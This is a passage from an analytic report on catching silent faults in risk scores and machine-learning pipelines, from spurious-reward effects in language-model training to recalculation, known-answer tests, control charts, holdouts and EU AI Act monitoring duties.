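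This is good evidence of contamination, but weaker evidence that it caused the whole gain. Long calculations with awkward decimals differ from the problems in MATH-500, and so few answers matched exactly that Wu and colleagues had to give partial credit for near misses. Their explanation is also compatible with clipping, since they argue that the clipping limit favours memorised answers because the model already gives them a high probability. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly proposes that spurious rewards switch the model from general reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

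The starting score is another possible problem. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat format greatly lowered the accuracy of the untrained Qwen models, so some of the apparent learning was the models adjusting to the format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores in several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised evaluations and found discrepancies. They argue that training should at least improve scores more than a better prompt does, since changing the prompt requires no training.

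Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both main explanations. They derive a mathematical bound on the clipping bias and conclude that the bias is too small to provide a useful learning signal, although clipping makes the model's answers less varied. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama models and the reasoning model QwQ, which contamination of Qwen2.5-Math cannot explain. However, they cite experiments by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards did not consistently help and sometimes did harm.

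Memorised training questions probably don't explain every gain. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (October 2026) describes training an early version of OLMo-2 with coin-toss rewards on "questions" made of random tokens. When the random tokens came with an instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, accuracy on separate test problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The result was sharply different without the instruction. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. Part of the increase may come from learning to put the answer in the requested format, since a starting score can be low because the grader could not read some correct solutions.

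*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, reports that the dispute is still open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. The studies do agree that strong existing abilities can outweigh a bad reward, and that a test older than the model can make almost any reward look useful.

### Controls that would expose the errors

The sepsis agents' good results were false because the test data contained the same timing error as the training data. The language model did answer more MATH-500 problems correctly, but the developers would have been wrong to attribute the improvement to the reward. If a faulty join had attached each reward to the wrong answer during an ordinary training run, accuracy might still have risen by about 21 points, and a team that expected an improvement would have had little reason to look for a bug.

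A second training run with deliberately random rewards would help expose a broken reward signal when test results look good. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, correct rewards added only 7.7 points more than random ones. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends such runs as a diagnostic control, along with tests on several model families. One random run is not enough, because chance alone can move the result up or down. Testing a second family is also less dependable than it seemed in 2025, since later experiments found gains from random rewards in Llama and OLMo models as well. Testing on problems written after the model's training would show whether it had memorised the old ones, but would not reveal every other cause of a gain.

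A random baseline would not have exposed the timing errors in the medical agents. Frost and colleagues used a scale on which a random policy scores zero, and the faulty agents still scored far above zero in estimates from averaged records. Switching algorithms did not help either, since all three failed with four-hour windows. Developers need either a simulator with realistic timing or test data built from the original timestamps, in which each decision is paired only with readings that already existed. Someone outside the team can prepare the test data, but the data are independent only if that person starts from the raw records. A second team that followed the usual method for sepsis data would probably have repeated the error, as most published papers did.

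Developers of ordinary risk scores can use a similar random control, but they often train a model from scratch, so it has no earlier abilities for random training to bring out. If the invented agency shuffled the outcomes in its training data and retrained its model, the AUC on correctly labelled test cases should average about 0.5 over repeated shuffles. A clearly higher average would mean that something other than the training outcomes was producing the good result. But the check would miss a leak from an input that staff fill in only after the event. Shuffling would break the link between that input and the training outcomes, so the AUC would still fall to about 0.5.

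## Which checks catch silent faults

The OxRec case suggests that checks that don't need outcome data usually catch a software fault sooner and with less effort than checks that do. But they have to cover the step where the fault lies, and many miss scores that have been shuffled between cases because they never compare a score with the case it belongs to. Outcome data is still necessary for judging the model, since recalculating a score correctly doesn't show whether the formula is any good.

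### Calculating the score a second time

A reference implementation is a separate program that calculates the same score. Ideally, someone writes it from the published formula without looking at the live code. Staff then run the same cases through both programs and investigate any difference too large to be rounding error. If the hospital's screen shows 79% for the 70-year-old patient in the readmission example and the second program returns 45%, at least one program is wrong.

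Checking a few cases is often enough to find a fault. If a fault changes a share f of all scores, a random sample of n cases misses it with probability (1 − f)^n. In Allegheny County, where 78% of the displayed scores were wrong, three random calls would have had a 99% chance of including a wrong one. At Equifax, where the share was about 12%, a 95% chance would have required 24 scores. For a fault that affects one case in 1,000, a 95% chance requires about 3,000 cases. A program can compare that many overnight, so sample size matters mainly when people recalculate scores by hand.

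The second program, which recomputes the scores as a check, has to start from the original records. If Allegheny County had given it the live system's inputs, it would have received the same false zeros and returned the same wrong scores. The comparison also has to use the score shown on the user's screen. A faulty join attaches scores to the wrong people after the model has finished, so the model's output would still match the second program's.

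Two programs can also agree because they share a mistake, as most of the published sepsis research shared a timing error. Recalculating results from OxRec's formulas could not have revealed that Dutch officers used a different definition of employment from the one used in the Swedish data.

### Cases with a known answer

A known-answer test runs a case whose correct score is already known through the live system and checks whether the system returns that score. Once someone has worked out the correct scores, the test needs no second program, so an organisation can repeat it every day and after every software change.

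The faults a test can find depend on the cases chosen. Six invented people would have covered the coding mistakes in OxRec's formula for general reoffending: one never detained, one detained for three months and one for a year, each with and without drug misuse. The test would have needed to compare exact percentages, because the wrong weight for drug misuse changed a score by at most two points and often left the category unchanged.

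Test cases with known answers also expose shuffled scores quickly. If scores run from 1 to 20 and each is equally common, a test case would receive its correct score by chance one time in 20, and three test cases would all receive theirs one time in 8,000.

A test case can become outdated without anyone noticing. In Boston, a test patient set up before amiodarone's code changed would have kept the old code and continued to trigger the thyroid reminder. Staff therefore need to re-enter some test cases through the same screens and data feeds that real cases use.

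A test with a fixed date could not have caught Equifax's fault, because the live code used a fixed date too. A test can catch this kind of fault only if its account ages and someone recalculates the expected score as it does.

Staff might act on invented test cases in a live database, or the cases might end up in statistics and training data, so they need a label that every later step can detect. But if the software treats labelled cases differently, the test no longer covers the processing that real cases go through.

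### Comparing live inputs with recalculated ones

Training-serving skew can arise when different programs prepare the training data and the live inputs. To measure it, staff set the live system to store the inputs behind each score. They later rebuild the same inputs from the original records and compare the two versions.

A simple count of mismatches would raise too many alarms. In Michigan, most inputs differed at least once, partly because staff had completed records later, but the differences had little effect on the ranking.

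Timestamps distinguish these late entries from faults. If a hotline recorded three calls about a family in 2014 and the tool read zero in 2017, a late entry could not explain the difference. The comparison should therefore use only values that existed when the system calculated the score. It should also weight each mismatch by how much it changes the score, because a wrong value does little harm in an input with almost no weight.

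This method would not find OxRec's swapped formulas, which worked on correct inputs, or a shuffle after scoring.

### Limits on missing values and zeros

A check that takes less work is to count how often each input is missing or zero. Suppose 30% of families in the training data had no earlier calls, and a fault raises the share to 45% in live use. Among 1,000 live cases, the share varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 1.4 percentage points, so an alarm at 35% would catch the fault and almost never go off when there is no fault.

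The limit has to be set from data the fault has not affected. In Allegheny County the zeros were present from the launch, so a limit set from the first months of live data would have treated them as normal. A limit set from the training data could have caught them if they were frequent enough to stand out.

Google has automated checks of this kind. Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues (2019), in *Data Validation for Machine Learning*, argue that data deserve as much care as algorithms, since input errors can cancel out any gain from a better model. Google's system relies on a schema, a written description of the data the model should receive, such as which inputs it needs and what values they may take. One product team found that its live data contained more inputs than its training data. Hundreds of Google teams use the system to check several petabytes of data a day. This is good evidence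 that it is practical on a large scale, but it doesn't show how many faults the system misses.

False alarms are a persistent weakness. *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of a new method at a large technology company. Its precision, the share of alarms that were justified, was on average 2.1 times that of an earlier method. If one alarm in five had been justified before, about two in five would be justified now, and staff would still find nothing wrong when they checked most alarms.

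### Charts of scores and alerts

Many organisations monitor the distribution of scores, for example by charting the daily average or the number of cases above a cut-off. Such a chart can reveal a fault that pushes many scores in one direction. If the readmission model receives every patient's age in decades instead of years, its average risk drops the same day.

A chart of the score distribution stays the same when scores are assigned to the wrong people, because it depends only on which scores are in the list. Collecting more data or using a more sensitive statistical test on that distribution cannot detect the error.

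A hospital that scores its patients every day can detect the shuffle by charting the correlation between each day's scores and the previous day's. Each patient's score should change little overnight, so the correlation might normally be 0.9. After a fresh shuffle it would be about zero, and with 100 patients chance would rarely raise it above 0.2. The check fails if the faulty join gives each patient the same wrong person's score every day. To catch that case too, the hospital can chart the correlation between the displayed scores and an important input, such as the number of past admissions, taken directly from the patients' records.

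Control charts, which factories have long used to monitor production, help decide when a change is large enough to investigate. For a count that averages c, a common choice is to raise an alarm when the count is outside c ± 3√c. Boston's reminder about lead tests appeared about 208 times a day, so the limits would be about 165 and 251, and a fall to zero would raise an alarm. Quiet weekends would need separate limits. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (2022), a perspective article on hospital AI, recommends such charts because they can keep false alarms below a chosen rate while detecting important changes as early as possible.

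### How well charts found faults in hospital alerts

*Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record* (Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues, 2017) reports the most informative test of control charts. The test used up to five years of data on 226 alerts at a hospital in Portland, Oregon. One expert looked at every alert's chart and picked out 21 with unusual patterns. The team then checked edit histories and work logs and spoke to the staff concerned. They traced four of the patterns to malfunctions and found innocent explanations for eight, but could not explain the other nine.

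Neither users nor the hospital's analysts had noticed any of the four malfunctions. One alert checked whether doctors ordered the blood thinner enoxaparin through a special form by looking for a dummy entry in the drug list. When pharmacy staff made a new list containing the real entry, the alert went from firing 60 to 100 times a month to fewer than ten. Another alert reminded staff to give a flu vaccine before discharge. Analysts switched it off after each flu season and twice forgot to switch it back on.

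Kassakian and colleagues also ran control charts on the 154 alerts with a steady enough history. The charts detected 18 of the 19 unusual patterns in this group (95%) but also flagged 44 other alerts, so only 29% of the flagged alerts matched the expert's choices.

Both percentages measure agreement with one expert's visual judgment, not with confirmed faults. A second expert agreed with all ten of the charts he saw, but nobody investigated the 44 extra alarms, and some may have been real malfunctions that the first expert missed. The percentages also count detections of patterns that turned out to be harmless as successes. The workload seems manageable either way, since 62 suspicious alerts in five years is about one a month, although a single alert could repeat.

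A chart shows when something changed but may not show why. In October 2010 someone edited the Portland hospital's alert for heart patients so that more drugs would suppress it. The number of alerts should have fallen, but it at least doubled, and the pharmacy specialists could not explain the increase even years later.

More elaborate statistics are not necessarily better. *Using statistical anomaly detection models to find clinical decision support malfunctions* (Ray, McEvoy and colleagues, 2018) tested six models on four alerts with known malfunctions, including Boston's lead and thyroid reminders. Five models detected the faults in the lead reminder and a pneumococcal vaccination reminder. The sixth, EDM, detected the fault in the thyroid reminder, where the number of alerts had fallen slowly. A hospital might therefore need more than one model. The test also provides little evidence of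 how often the models would raise false alarms across hundreds of working alerts, because it used four alerts that were all chosen for having failed.

### Counting hits among flagged cases

Where acting on a flag does not change the outcome, checking the outcomes of 20 flagged cases is usually enough to tell a working model from one whose scores have been completely shuffled. The invented agency could raise an alarm if four or fewer of the 20 are hits. That happens about 5% of the time at its normal hit rate of 40%, and 96% of the time when the scores are shuffled and the hit rate is 10%.

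Repeating the test increases the risk of a false alarm. An agency that applies this rule to a new batch of 20 every month has a 47% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. If it raises an alarm only at two hits or fewer, the yearly risk drops to about 4%. It then catches a shuffle only 68% of the time from one batch, but about 90% of the time within two batches.

Detecting a fault in a weaker model takes many more cases. The figures below are for a test that wrongly rejects a working model 5% of the time and detects the fault 80% of the time.

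| Normal hit rate | Hit rate with the fault | Flagged cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 25% (half the scores shuffled) | About 60 |
| 25% | 10% (all scores shuffled) | About 40 |
| 15% | 10% (all scores shuffled) | About 280 |

In the last row, a caseworker who handles 20 flagged cases a month would need 14 months of results to notice that her scores had become random. If she pooled her results with 13 colleagues, they would need one month.

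### Tracking AUC and calibration

An organisation that knows the outcomes of all cases can also chart the AUC. The invented agency has about 830 cases a month, 83 of them with the event, so its monthly AUC would usually lie between 0.75 and 0.87 when the true value is 0.81. A drop to 0.5, or even to the 0.66 of a half-shuffle, would be obvious in a single month. Detecting a drop of 0.02 with any confidence would take about a year's cases, because it is small compared with the normal monthly variation.

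Calibration charts should include the slope, since a shuffle changes it but leaves the average risk as it was.

Both measures can be calculated only once the outcomes are known, and they shift when staff prevent the events that the model predicted. An organisation that sees a drop can recalculate the scores to find out whether the software is at fault.

### Holding some cases back

A randomised holdout is a small random share of cases that staff handle without regard to the score. It removes the ambiguity that arises when help prevents the event. Suppose the agency withholds its help from 20 randomly chosen flagged cases. About eight of these people would have the event if the model were working, and about two after a shuffle. The agency can therefore use the rule of four hits or fewer again.

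Help prevents three-quarters of events at this agency, so six of those eight people would have escaped the event if the agency had treated them normally. A 60-case test for a half-shuffle would result in 18 preventable events if the software is working. If the software is broken, the same test would result in far fewer, because randomly flagged people have a lower risk.

For some decisions, withholding help would do too much harm to justify a holdout. A child-protection agency, for example, cannot leave a child in apparent danger to find out whether its software works. A holdout is easier to justify when the help is unproven, when a short delay does little harm, or when there isn't enough help for everyone who needs it.

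The invented agency can also check outcomes just below the cut-off, without withholding help from anyone who would otherwise get it. It helps the 1,000 people with the highest scores, so the next few dozen get no help, although their risk is almost as high as that of the last person helped. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, about 25% of them have the event with the working model, and 10% do after a shuffle. About 40 cases are enough to tell the difference. This check works only if the agency learns the outcomes of people it did not help and its help stops sharply at the cut-off.

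A lottery around the cut-off would provide more evidence about whether the help works. If the agency chose at random among people ranked between 950 and 1,050, those who lost a place would lose it to people with almost the same risk, so the expected harm would be close to zero. They might still object, especially if nobody had told them about the lottery.

When an outcome is recorded only if someone looks for it, as with tax inspections, the agency needs to examine some random cases as well as flagged ones. If the hit rate among flagged cases falls from 40% to 20%, the score may have deteriorated or the event may have become rarer. A random sample helps to distinguish between these explanations because it gives the current base rate. However, staff then inspect fewer of the likelier cases.

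### Adding a little noise

Small random changes to a model's scores can show whether its predictions influence the data that its later predictions depend on. Wager, Chamandy and colleagues developed this method for a search engine in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (2014). Their example is a model that predicts which search results are news. The search engine features those results, more people click on them, and the extra clicks raise the model's scores for them.

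Today's and tomorrow's predictions for the same page will be similar whether or not today's influence tomorrow's, so a correlation between them isn't evidence of feedback. Turning the model off for a while would show whether there is feedback, but other parts of a large system may depend on it. Wager and colleagues instead add a small random number to each prediction before anyone uses it, and record that number. The number is unrelated to anything else that could affect later predictions, so if tomorrow's predictions are higher where today's number was higher, the published predictions must have caused the difference.

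In the simplest version, raising today's prediction by one unit raises tomorrow's by γ, which ordinary regression of tomorrow's predictions on today's noise can estimate. For n cases, the margin of error depends on

standard error of γ = spread of tomorrow's predictions / (spread of the noise × √n)

where each spread is a standard deviation. With 10,000 cases, a spread of 1 on the log-odds scale and noise of 0.1, the standard error is 0.1, so a γ of 0.3 would stand out clearly. Noise of that size typically changes a 40% risk to something between 38% and 42%. The estimate becomes more precise if the regression also allows for what today's prediction already reveals about tomorrow's. If that accounts for three-quarters of the variation, the standard error halves. Wager and colleagues extend the method to feedback that follows a curve or sets in suddenly.

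The pilot used a real classifier from the search engine and about 100,000 records, but the researchers added the feedback themselves, with half a dozen rules that raised an input after a high prediction. The pilot therefore tested whether the method could recover a known effect and did not show that the live search engine had one.

The method does not measure accuracy, and a shuffled score may cause no feedback. It is mainly useful here as a warning that when γ is large, later data partly reflect the score itself, so good agreement between them and the score is weak evidence that the score works. If γ suddenly drops to zero after months of clear feedback, a faulty join may be sending each case's noise to another case.

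### Checks during training

Developers usually monitor a model's loss, a measure of its errors, during training. Like a chart of risk scores, the loss can fail to reveal a fault. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes the training of BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter language model, on 384 processors over three and a half months. Copies of some weights that should have stayed identical drifted apart while the loss curve looked normal. The BLOOM team took ten days to notice the fault and four more to diagnose and repair it.

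The research tool TrainCheck checks for broken rules instead of strange results. It records what happens inside healthy training programs and infers rules that always hold, such as "these weights are the same on every processor", along with the conditions under which each rule applies. The conditions are necessary because most of a large model's weights are supposed to differ between processors. TrainCheck then tests a new program against the rules while that program runs. It needed only short runs on no more than four processors to infer the rule that BLOOM's training had broken.

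*Training with Confidence* reports a test on 20 real silent errors that the team reproduced.

| Method | Errors detected |
|---|---|
| TrainCheck | 18 of 20, each within one training step |
| Watching loss, accuracy and similar signals | 2 of 20 |
| Checking the shapes of inputs and outputs | 1 of 20 |

The signal-based methods found only cases in which the model had stopped learning entirely. One of them also raised many alarms during healthy training, no matter how the team adjusted it. TrainCheck missed an error that ended training too early and another in the code for saving a model. It detected six new errors in open reports from users, and developers had confirmed and fixed the causes of three.

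On 63 training programs without known faults, TrainCheck's false-positive rate stayed below 2% when the tool had learned from five or six similar programs, and below 5% with two or three. These rates are probably shares of rules, so even a low rate may mean many false alarms. The team collected 8,172 rules for PyTorch alone, and 2% of those would be about 160.

All 20 errors concerned neural networks, and none was a wrong risk score in live use, so the 90% detection rate does not apply to systems like OxRec. But these systems can still be checked against rules that always hold in a sound pipeline. One such rule is that the score on the screen equals the score in the model's log for the same person. A faulty join breaks this rule immediately.

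*torchtest2* (2026) tests the checks themselves by inserting silent bugs into healthy models and recording which testing tools detect them. An agency could do the same with a copy of its prediction pipeline by swapping two weights, blanking an input or shuffling the scores, and seeing which alarms go off. This would reveal gaps in its monitoring before a real fault did, but only for the kinds of fault the agency inserted.

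### Checks on language-model services

Language models are harder to check because they can answer the same question in different ways. A known-answer test, which compares the output with a stored answer, can reduce this variation by making the software always choose the most probable token. Some mismatches are still harmless because different chips round numbers slightly differently, so comparing token probabilities is safer than requiring identical text.

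Checking for a specific symptom takes far fewer answers than measuring average quality. If a fault puts Thai characters into 1% of English answers, a search for unexpected characters has a 95% chance of finding at least one case in 300 answers. But the search would miss answers that are worse in other ways.

To catch a routing fault like Anthropic's, tests have to go through the same routing as users' requests. If 16% of conversations go to the wrong servers, 18 separate test conversations have a 96% chance of including at least one that does. Eighteen messages in a single conversation may all go to the same server, so they may have little more chance of reaching a wrong one than a single message would. Logging which kind of server answered each request would be more reliable, because no one would have to notice a decline in quality.

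### Matching checks to faults

The table separates documented matches from inferred ones. A match is documented if the check revealed or measured the fault, or if it was in use and missed it. The QRISK2 row concerns SystmOne, a record system for British general practices. In 2016, Britain's medicines regulator disclosed that the system's heart-risk calculator had given some patients wrong scores.

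| Fault | A check that catches it | Basis | A check likely to miss it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OxRec: swapped formulas | Recalculation with the published formulas | Documented | Limits on missing values, since the inputs were present | Inferred |
| OxRec: wrong weight for drug misuse | Known-answer test that includes a drug user | Inferred | AUC over time, since the effect is small | Inferred |
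| QRISK2 in SystmOne: wrong scores for some patients | Recalculation from patients' original records | Inferred | Outcomes, since the score covers ten years | Inferred |
| Allegheny: false zeros | Recalculation with corrected inputs | Documented | Second program that uses the live inputs | Inferred |
| Anthropic: requests sent to the wrong servers | Test conversations on the users' route | Inferred | The company's evaluations | Documented |
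| Anthropic: wrong tokens | Search for unexpected characters | Inferred | The company's evaluations | Documented |
| Shuffled scores | Known-answer test, or correlation with patients' records | Inferred | Distribution of scores | Certain from the arithmetic |

Most documented matches between checks and faults come from investigations after the fact. The Dutch inspectors and the Allegheny researchers showed that recalculation can measure such faults, but neither of the organisations running the systems was routinely recalculating when its fault began. The case for routine use rests more on the logic of each check than on field trials.

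### Who responds to an alarm

A check is useful only if somebody acts on the result. If a measurement follows a bell curve, it falls outside limits of three standard deviations 0.27% of the time even when the system is working properly. A hospital that checks 200 control charts every day would therefore get almost 200 false alarms a year, while one that checks 200 charts of monthly totals would get six or seven. Monthly totals cause less alert fatigue, but a fault can run for weeks before it shows.

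Exact checks avoid the trade-off. A known-answer test has no natural variation, so it can run every hour without raising false alarms by chance. Organisations with little time for monitoring would do well to start with these tests, then add statistical charts for the faults the tests miss.

*Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* stresses that investigating an alarm takes close cooperation between the model's developer, clinicians, IT staff and statisticians. A clinician can recognise an implausible score but usually cannot trace it through the code, and the developer may not know that a clinic has closed or a form has changed.

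Users' reports have to reach the same people, which mostly did not happen at the Boston hospital.

Someone also has to combine reports from different users. Suppose a working score clashes sharply with a caseworker's own reading of the file in 10% of cases. A caseworker who sees two clashes in five cases has little reason for concern, since a working score would produce at least two about 8% of the time. If ten caseworkers each see two in five, the total is 20 in 50, which would happen by chance less than one time in a million. Each caseworker might reasonably keep quiet, and only someone who receives all ten reports can see that the score is probably broken.

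That person needs the authority to suspend the score and enough technical help to find the cause. *WHERE DOES RESPONSIBILITY LIE?*, a legal analysis of flawed decision support in medicine, distinguishes errors in the software from errors clinicians make because of a confusing screen. A complaint about a "wrong score" could refer to either. Recalculating the patient's score is a quick way to tell which.

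### The duty to monitor in European law

The European Union's AI Act requires monitoring of high-risk systems, which include those used for credit scoring, some used in law enforcement and many medical devices. Providers must collect and analyse data on each system's performance throughout its lifetime. Organisations that use a system must monitor its operation according to the provider's instructions and report serious incidents. These duties give users' complaints a formal route to the people who can repair the software.

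The duty does not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment moved the start of the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

The Act does not require known-answer tests or any other particular check. A provider could collect years of data on the distribution of scores and still miss a complete shuffle of them, and it is unclear whether a regulator would accept that as adequate monitoring. Systems already in use when the rules start are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply eventually. A fault present since launch could therefore continue for years before the law requires anyone to look for it.
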